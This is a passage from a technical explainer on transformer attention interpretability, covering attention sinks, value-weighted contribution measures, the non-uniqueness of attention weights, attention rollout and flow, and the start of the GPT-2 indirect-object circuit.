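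The sink isn't always the first token. BERT gives high weights to punctuation and to the separator that marks the end of each passage. Image transformers split a picture into patches, and their sinks are often patches of plain background. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right, have sinks that move from one step to the next.

Su and colleagues count a position as a sink only if it draws high attention and contains little information, so their definition partly settles what a head gets from reading a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by attention alone. A position is a sink for a group of other positions if each of them gives it a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. Under this definition, what the head gets from reading the sink has to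 be measured.

### What a position adds to the output

The vector that a head writes depends on the values as well as the weights. Let $u_j = x_j W_{OV}$ be the value at position $j$ after the OV map, which is what the head would write if it gave that position all its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector:

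$$\|a_{ij}u_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|u_j\|$$

They applied this measure to BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The separator had very high attention weights, but its weighted vectors were generally short. The heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest values, which largely cancelled the high weights. The rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Punctuation and the special token at the start of the text showed the same pattern more weakly.

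Among ordinary words, rare ones also had longer values than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its value. Attention weights were almost uncorrelated with frequency rank (0.06). BERT therefore gave less influence to common words like "the" in a way that an attention map would not show.

Short value vectors at sinks are common in newer models too. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that value vectors in the diffusion language model LLaDA had an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens.

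Length can't show whether a position adds to the head's output or works against it. The contribution weight of Cunningham and Muça Cirone includes direction as well. If $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the contribution of position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i\cdot a_{ij}u_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\times\frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\times\cos(o_i,u_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value and the output. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Because the weighted values add up to $o_i$, the contributions at each position sum to 1, as attention weights do. But a contribution can be negative, and others can then exceed 1. Researchers can calculate contributions within one head, or compare positions across heads by using the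 whole layer's output as $o_i$.

Suppose a head reads from three tokens, the first of which is a sink:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weighted value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | −0.35 |
| Second | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 1.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 |

The weighted values sum to an output of (0.22, 0.05), with a length of about 0.226. The first token's value has a length of 0.1, which is 0.443 times the output's length, and its cosine with the output is −0.975. Its contribution is therefore 0.80 × 0.443 × (−0.975), or about −0.35. Despite having 80 per cent of the attention, the first token slightly shortens the output, and the second token supplies nearly all of it. The norm measure gives the three tokens 0.08, 0.30 and 0.05, so it also ranks the second token highest, but it doesn't show that the first token's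 contribution is negative.

The model's answer also depends on the final matrix and on later layers, so a contribution of 1.30 does not mean that the second token supports that answer.

### Removing the tokens that each measure ranks highest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) to test which measure best identifies the tokens a model needs. They compared raw attention, attention multiplied by value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. In each head, they scored a token by averaging the measure over all the positions that could attend to it.

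They then set the values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They also did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens, which should hardly change perplexity if the ranking is good.

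Contribution weights did best and raw attention did worst on both tests, for both maths problems and educational web pages. Adding direction to the measure improved it more than adding length did. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on standard benchmark questions at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove.

These tests protected the sinks from removal. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks have no meaning, so deleting them would confuse a test of which meaningful tokens matter. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing tokens by contribution weight damaged them more gradually. They conclude that attention wrongly ranks structural sinks as the most critical tokens. But in these tests the better ranking is the one whose top tokens do more damage when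 removed, so attention would have won with sinks included. The advantage of contribution weights is therefore in ranking the other tokens. For sinks, the amount a token adds doesn't measure the harm from removing it.

In a further analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, attention was a poor predictor of a sink's contribution. Attention weights alone explained only 8 per cent of the variance in contribution weights for the first token, compared with 45 per cent for later tokens. For later tokens, attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent. The first token's average contribution was 0.24 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, well below its average attention of 0.63. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 0.14 and 0.71, though the paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error.

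### Zeroing a value and deleting a position

In the example with three tokens, there are two ways to remove the first. Zeroing its value leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the output becomes (0.30, 0.05), about 1.35 times as long as the original. Deleting the position also removes its score from the softmax. The remaining weights must again sum to 1, so they rise from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25. The output becomes (1.5, 0.25), about 6.7 times as long as the original.

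The difference follows from splitting the output into two parts. Let $m_i$ be the average of the other values, using their attention weights rescaled to sum to 1. With the sink at position 1,

$$o_i = a_{i1}u_1 + (1-a_{i1})\,m_i$$

Zeroing the sink's value removes only the first term. Deleting the sink also replaces the factor $1-a_{i1}$ with 1. This makes the rest of the output 5 times larger when the sink's weight is 0.80, and 100 times larger when it is 0.99. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes $1-a_{i1}$ as an implicit gate, because it controls how much of the other tokens' information gets through. A sink can therefore add almost nothing to the output and still be needed to keep the output small.

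The choice between the two interventions matters for any study that removes parts of an attention map. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights in their classifiers, so they deleted positions. Attention knockout does the same when it blocks a link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed values instead.

Xiao and colleagues discovered the effect of deleting the first tokens while trying to reduce the memory needed for long conversations. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it can use them again. Storing only the most recent ones saves memory, but Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60,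 so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

The size of the effect varied greatly among models. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity over 400,000 tokens of text with different numbers of initial tokens kept:

| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
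| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to the softmax. Without the initial tokens, its denominator loses a large term and the weights on all other tokens change, as the example shows. However, dropping a token from memory removes its value as well as its weight, so the experiment can't show how much each loss contributed.

Fesser and colleagues tested them separately in image transformers. They selected sinks with very short values and measured how much each intervention changed the final vectors for the image patches. Setting the sink's value to zero or replacing it with the value of a sink from another image changed these vectors little. Removing attention to the sink or giving the sink an ordinary token's value changed them much more. So the model needed these sinks to receive attention while adding almost nothing to the output.

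A model may also need a sink even when it needs few of the heads that use it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the beginning-of-sequence marker can severely damage a model that has learned to rely on it, while many of the heads that attend to it seem redundant. A head that gives nearly all its weight to a short value vector outputs almost nothing, so removing the head loses little, but removing the marker forces all such heads to output something at once.

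### Why sinks form

The most common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to read. If it attends to a token with a near-zero value, it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's separator plays this role, which they called a no-op ("no operation"). Kobayashi and colleagues' finding of short weighted vectors supports their suggestion.

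*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It considers a task in which the model must act only when a trigger appears in the text. To make its error vanishingly small, a model with a single softmax attention layer must place nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some such position. ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink. The proof covers one kind of task, but the paper also points to a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves similarly. The head attends to various positions in computer code, but almost entirely to the first position in Wikipedia text.

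The softmax explains why there is a sink, but not why it is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues point out that all later tokens can read the first one, so training can easily turn it into a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never reads any other token. Its vector is therefore the same whatever text follows, and a head can rely on that.

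Diffusion language models and image transformers also have sinks, though they lack the mask that prevents tokens from reading later ones. The mask therefore seems to determine where a sink forms rather than whether one does. Zhang and colleagues tested this in diffusion models by adding a special token that could read only itself but that all others could read. The token worked about equally well at the start and the end of the sequence. It raised accuracy on an easy science test from 44.7 to 55.5 per cent in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 65.5 to 68.2 per cent in one with 1.5 billion. Most other benchmarks improved as well. As the added token cannot gather information from the text, the gain must come from giving the other tokens a constant position to read.

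Xiao and colleagues had tried a similar token in small left-to-right language models. Llama-2's training texts often began at an arbitrary point, which may explain why the model needed to keep up to four initial tokens. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with the same learned token at the start of every text, keeping that one token gave a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model needed to keep two initial tokens to reach 18.05.

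They also trained a model with a built-in sink whose key and value were both zero. This is the same as adding 1 to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights can now sum to less than 1, so a head can write nothing without attending to any token. But the model still used its initial tokens as sinks, and its perplexity was 19.90 when it kept one of them and 18.01 when it kept four. The built-in sink's score is always 0, so a head can give it most of the weight only by making all other scores strongly negative. A learned token can have a key that scores higher with some queries than with others, and it can also have a non-zero value. The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages explains the difference.

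Even a learned sink may not completely replace the first token as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports testing a learned sink modelled on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. It absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* describes another explanation, proposed by Barbero and colleagues, in which sinks slow this mixing by drawing attention away from other tokens. This is compatible with the no-op account. Heads that write little also mix little, so the proposal would explain why it may be useful for many heads to be inactive at once.

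### No-op, suppressor or carrier of shared information

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks in language models actively suppress information from other tokens, rather than only holding surplus attention, because the first token's value vector tends to point away from theirs. A sink that only held surplus attention should have a value vector close to zero, and zeroing it should do no harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the others, which averaged about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar opposition in all five of their models, with typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2. The opposition is consistent but slight, since a cosine of −0.2 is an angle of about 102 degrees.

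It can still change how a head switches off. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the output was shortest when the sink's weight was below 1. If the sink were just a short vector, we would expect the output to shrink steadily as that weight approached 1. The three-token example behaves the same way if the second and third tokens keep their 3-to-1 ratio of weights while the sink's weight changes. At a weight of 1, the output is the sink's value, which has length 0.1. At a weight of about 0.94, the sink cancels most of the second token's contribution, and the output's length is only about 0.015.

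Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the purpose of this cancellation is to remove the combined contribution of irrelevant tokens. A head gives each of these tokens a small weight, but their values point in loosely the same direction, so the contributions add up. A sink whose value points the other way can cancel the sum. When they set the sink's value to zero, the shortest head outputs turned towards the direction shared by the other tokens' values.

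They also gradually shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, which is hard to explain if the sink is an empty placeholder. But the result would also fit a model that has learned to rely on some small constant vector from the sink, whatever its direction. Rotating the vector without shortening it would help distinguish these possibilities. The result is also harder to interpret because the first token attends only to itself, so shrinking its value changes its own residual stream and therefore the keys and values that later layers compute from it.

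The first token may suppress other tokens in many individual heads, but its average contribution, summed over a layer's heads, was positive in every Llama model measured. This means that it adds more to the layer's output than it takes away.

A third view is that sinks distribute information to the whole sequence. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that process text, sound and video, and describes a sink's value as a shared term that attention adds to the output at every position. In one test, setting the largest entries of the sinks' keys to zero reduced the attention the sinks received and lowered performance on two audio-visual benchmarks. This shows that performance depended on attention to the sinks, which the no-op account also predicts. The test gives little evidence about what the sinks carry, because it changed their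 keys but not their values.

In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token cannot normally carry information about the text that follows. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in one layer, so that the beginning-of-sequence marker could attend to the whole prompt. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. A sink can therefore be made to carry information, but the change also weakened the sink, because later positions gave the marker less attention and the prompt more. Sinks later in the text differ because they can already attend to the tokens before them.

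Fesser and colleagues looked for both no-op and information-carrying sinks in image transformers, where any position can read any other. They first trained small models on tasks that required one kind or the other. When a head had to copy some inputs and write nothing for others, it learned to use a sink with a value vector near zero. When the model had to add information from one token to all the others, it learned a sink with a value vector of ordinary length. Both sinks would look like a bright column on an attention map. The second kind, which they call a broadcast sink, is recognisable because the head writes nearly the same vector to every position.

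They found both no-op and broadcast sinks in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and wrote nearly the same vector to every position. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value substantially changed the final vectors for the image patches, while zeroing a no-op sink's value did not. But replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. So the broadcast sinks they tested mostly wrote the same thing for every image, closer to a constant correction than to a summary of the picture.

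The two kinds of sink can also respond differently to a change in design. In gated attention, the model multiplies each head's output by a learned factor, so a head doesn't need a sink to write nothing. Some recent language models use such gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 24 gated attention layers alongside 69 layers of another type that carry a fixed-size running memory. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image transformer with gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, and penalising attention for carrying it, reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image.

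## BERT positions that no longer stand for single words

After a few layers of BERT, the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens, so attention to a position is no longer simply attention to the word printed there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gave this as one of two reasons to doubt that an attention map, which labels each row and column with a token, shows how a head combines single words. The other is that, if a text is long enough, many different sets of weights would give a head exactly the same output.

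### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head reads from three positions whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 give an output of 0.49 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1. Weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 also give 1, so nobody could tell from the output which of these weights the head had used.

The same can happen with full value vectors. Let $u_j$ again be the value at position $j$ after the OV map, and let $b_j$ be a change in that position's weight. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to 1 if

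$$\sum_j b_j u_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j b_j = 0$$

A head in BERT computes each $u_j$ from a value vector with $d_v = 64$ entries, so the first condition gives at most 64 equations, and the second adds one more. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ unknowns, so non-zero solutions exist whenever $n > d_v + 1$, or at least 66 tokens in BERT. The new weights must also be non-negative. Since softmax weights are positive, Brunner and colleagues scale any solution down until adding it to the original weights leaves them all positive. This leaves infinitely many alternatives, though they may lie close to the original if the head gives one position almost all of its weight.

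These alternative weights preserve the head's whole output vector, so switching to them cannot affect any later layer. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights only had to preserve a classifier's answer.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. If $N$ is the set of all changes $b$ that satisfy the first condition, and $a$ is one row of weights, its effective attention is

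$$a^{\text{eff}} = a - \text{proj}_N(a)$$

where $\text{proj}_N(a)$ is the part of $a$ that lies in $N$. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A standard factorisation of the value matrix, the singular value decomposition, gives perpendicular directions that span $N$, and they subtract the part of each row along those directions. In the example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4). The entries need not sum to 1, and they can be negative.

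In BERT, effective attention differs from raw attention mainly at the separator. Clark and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that over half of the raw attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, and that changing this attention hardly affected the output. Brunner and colleagues found no such peak in effective attention. Raw and effective attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer.

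Sun and Marasović compared them on five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention maps by shape. On a paraphrase task, the share of maps with mainly vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to special tokens, fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent. On sentiment classification, it fell only from 17.6 to 14.6 per cent. The separator and punctuation generally lost weight to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The special token at the start of the text kept its weight, although it had lost that weight in the one example that Brunner and colleagues examined closely.

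Effective attention is an imperfect record of routing because it depends only on the head's output and the values. A position with a value of zero always gets an effective weight of zero, which is useful for sinks. But a position with an attention weight of zero can still get a nonzero effective weight. For example, if the attention weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the middle position can have an effective weight of 0.2. Positions with identical values always get identical effective weights, even if the head attended to only one of them. In one of Sun and Marasović's examples, effective attention highlights every mention of "antibiotics". Repeated words tend to have similar values, so the method may have produced part of this pattern.

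### Naim and Asher's objection

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) claim that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect, but they find no error in the proof by Brunner and colleagues. They prove again that the weights are not unique once a text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, the same threshold Brunner and colleagues found. They also write that the earlier condition does not show that alternative weights satisfying the softmax's constraints exist, but Brunner and colleagues had proved in a separate step that they do.

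Naim and Asher disagree mainly with the remedy, objecting that effective attention is hard to interpret because it isn't a probability distribution. Their replacement, efficient attention, removes only changes that satisfy both conditions above, so its entries still sum to 1. In the example, these changes are the multiples of (1, −2, 1).

| Attention weights | Head output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
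|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.03 | (0, 0.006, 0.012) | (0.82, 0.33, −0.15) |

Naim and Asher claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but the last row is a counterexample. They prove the result for two positions, then try to extend it one position at a time. Each extension eliminates one weight, and the argument requires the remaining weights to sum to 1, which they may not. The last row also resembles an attention sink, with a value of 0 and nearly all the weight. Effective attention removes the sink, while efficient attention leaves it with a weight of 0.82.

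Their experiments used the classifiers of Wiegreffe and Pinter, not transformers. They found that replacing the weights with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, which the algebra guarantees. To show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they replaced each weight with 1 minus that weight. In any text of more than two words, the new weights sum to more than 1, and this larger total may have changed the predictions.

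Naim and Asher also argue that if attention played no role, a transformer would perform no better than its feed-forward layers. This is a good reason to think models need attention, but it doesn't make the weights unique or show which positions mattered.

### Weights that queries and keys could produce

A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues ignored this limit. The scores for a text of $n$ tokens form an $n \times n$ table. If queries and keys have 64 entries, the table has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 rows. An alternative set of weights may require a table of higher rank, which queries and keys of that size can't produce.

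To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer to classify IMDb reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights and worked back to scores that would produce them, choosing the free constants to keep the rank low. Every resulting table of scores had full rank, which exceeded the limit of 64.

The experiment rules out these alternatives but not all others, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights can still be non-unique. A random search would probably miss low-rank alternatives, because random tables almost never have low rank. There is also reason to expect such alternatives. If we change all the keys slightly, the weights change. But each position's query has 64 entries, as many as each value vector, so we can usually adjust the queries until every output returns to what it was. In a text of 66 tokens or more,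 the resulting weights generally still differ from the original ones.

But a trained model's matrices and the text determine its queries and keys, so it can't adjust them in this way either. Each text produces exactly one set of weights, which a researcher can read directly. The non-uniqueness result concerns inferring a head's weights from its output. It means that some differences between maps would not change the output, but it doesn't make the map wrong about where the head read.

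Different weights that give the same output on one text can give different outputs when a value changes. If the middle value in the example rises from 1 to 5, the output stays at 1 with weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) but rises to 5 with (0, 1, 0). *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, in a single attention layer, heads with different query-key matrices cannot reproduce one another's outputs on every input. The outputs for all possible inputs therefore determine these matrices, except those of heads that cancel out.

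Developers can also change the design to make the weights unique for longer texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarged the value vectors to 512 entries and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them. This should make the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens, but in the trained model they were unique only up to about 380, possibly because words in longer texts have more similar values. Accuracy on IMDb was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design with 64-entry keys, but the new design had more parameters.

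### How much of a token remains at its position

Even when the weights are unique, they apply to hidden vectors. Brunner and colleagues tested whether these vectors still identify the tokens at their positions. They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase dataset through BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a token's input vector from the hidden vector at the same position. A prediction was correct if the nearest input vector from the same example belonged to the right token.

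On examples held out from training, the map identified 93 per cent of tokens in the last of BERT's 12 layers, compared with 1.7 per cent for random guessing. When hidden vectors were compared directly with input vectors, without a trained map, they stayed close up to layer 4, and after that the share of tokens identified fell steadily. The test was easier than naming a word from the whole vocabulary, because the choice was only among the tokens in the same example, 58 on average. The input vectors also include position information, which might have helped. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because other research had found that BERT discards much of that information after layer 3.

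The linear map is a probe, so it can show that the token is recoverable but not how much else the vector contains. For that, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden vector responds to small changes in each input vector. If $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$ and $x_j^{(l)}$ the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, the contribution of token $i$ is

$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\|\partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k\right\|}$$

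The tokens' contributions to each hidden vector add up to 100 per cent. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed more than any other. By the sixth layer, another token contributed more at 18 per cent of positions, and in the last two layers at 30 per cent.

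The original token's median share of 10.7 per cent is about six times the 1.7 per cent it would have if all 58 tokens had equal shares, but the other tokens together account for almost 90 per cent. Most of that came from nearby tokens, although distant ones mattered more in later layers. Nouns and verbs kept a larger share at their own positions than prepositions and determiners did.

These percentages measure sensitivity rather than amounts of information, and they depend on text length. On a dataset averaging 11 tokens per example, the original tokens' shares were slightly larger. A vector can respond to many tokens and still contain enough information to identify the one it started from, so a small share is compatible with a high rate of recovery.

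### Positions in language models

BERT learns by filling in masked words, which may lead it to retain information about the word at each position. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compares transformers trained to fill in masked words, predict the next word or translate. The vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed together in the higher layers of the next-word and translation models, but became distinct in the masked-word model. The 93 per cent figure may therefore not apply to language models that write from left to right.

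The information about the original tokens need not be lost, however. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, two different texts never produce the same hidden vectors. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six language models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the vectors. But each vector in such a model depends on all tokens up to its position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), so recovering the text does not show that each position represents one token.

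*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier findings that facts about "The Space Needle" were concentrated at the name's last token, "le". A left-to-right model can't add information about Seattle at "Space", because the next word might be "Station". An attention map might therefore show a strong link to "le" when the head is retrieving information about the landmark.

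*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave language models text split into single characters. It decoded the hidden vectors at these positions and recovered between 51.1 and 96.8 per cent of the distinct tokens the models would normally have received, depending on the model and dataset. An attention map of these layers would label the positions with single characters, although many of their vectors contained information about whole words.

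### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to account for mixing by following attention through all the layers back to the original tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads in each layer. If $A^{(l)}$ is the table of average weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself, rollout combines them equally and multiplies the results:

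$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5A^{(l)} + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream. Each entry of $R$ is the share of a final position that rollout attributes to an input token.

Consider two layers and three tokens. In layer 1, position 2 gives a weight of 0.9 to token 1 and 0.1 to itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. After adding the residual share, position 2 in layer 1 has 0.45 from token 1 and 0.55 from token 2. Position 3 in layer 2 has 0.4 from position 2 and 0.6 from itself. Its final shares are

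- token 1: 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18
- token 2: 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22
- token 3: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

Position 3 never attended to token 1, but rollout assigns token 1 a share of 18 per cent because position 3 attended to position 2, which had already attended to token 1. Blocking the direct link between position 3 and token 1 would not stop information from passing through position 2.

Attention flow treats the same combined weights as pipe capacities. For each input token, it finds the largest possible flow between that token and the final position. The smallest capacity along a single path limits its flow, so tokens 1, 2 and 3 receive 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. Tokens 1 and 2 receive the same value because the link from position 3 to position 2 limits both. The flows are calculated separately and need not sum to 1.

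Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. Raw attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69. The two methods therefore corrected a real problem in the later layers, but in this model they were barely better than first-layer attention at identifying the important words.

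The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentiment classification. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What rollout and flow leave out

The equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption. Without the residual stream, the shares in the example would be 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20, and token 1 would move from last place to first. The split also guarantees each token at least a half share of its own position after the first layer. Brunner and colleagues found a median share of 30.6 per cent for BERT, though their gradient measure isn't directly comparable.

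Both methods also ignore the value vectors and the OV map. In the example, the head in layer 2 may read only the part of position 2's vector that came from token 2, so nothing from token 1 reaches position 3. Rollout would still assign 0.18 to token 1. Averaging the heads also hides differences between them, and neither method tracks what the feed-forward layers do. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because their methods rest on simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but to describe how attention spreads across positions rather than how the hidden vectors change.

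Rollout also gives the same scores whichever answer it is supposed to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes when applying it to an image classifier. If a photograph contained evidence for one class and against another, rollout would produce the same map for both classes.

In left-to-right models, every position can attend to the early tokens but few can attend to the late ones, so Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and attention flow will both favour the start of the text unless researchers correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to text generation and compared it with its own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method. Attention flow required too much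 computation to test on large models. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by 16.

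## Name-copying heads in GPT-2 and the heads that oppose them

Rollout gives a token the same share whether it supports an answer or counts against it. This difference matters for some heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of the heads they found read from "Mary" and raise its score, while two others read from the same word and lower its score.

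### The task and its measure

The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the completed sentence. One name appears twice, and the answer is always the other one. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Their main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

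Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model, perhaps because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the repeated name.

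### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final vector from which the model computes its scores. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
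2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the feed-forward layers recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters. The three-name version has the same grammar as the original, but no name repeats, so it contains no clue to which name should come next. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

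They began with the final scores as the receiver, found the heads that affected them directly, and then searched for the heads that affected those heads. The search went backwards through the model, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order the model computes it.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit starts at the second "John", where two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and two induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They can find "went" because previous-token heads in earlier layers have written information about "John" at the position of "went". The attention map shows the link between "John" and "went", but not why attending to a verb would help to choose between two names.

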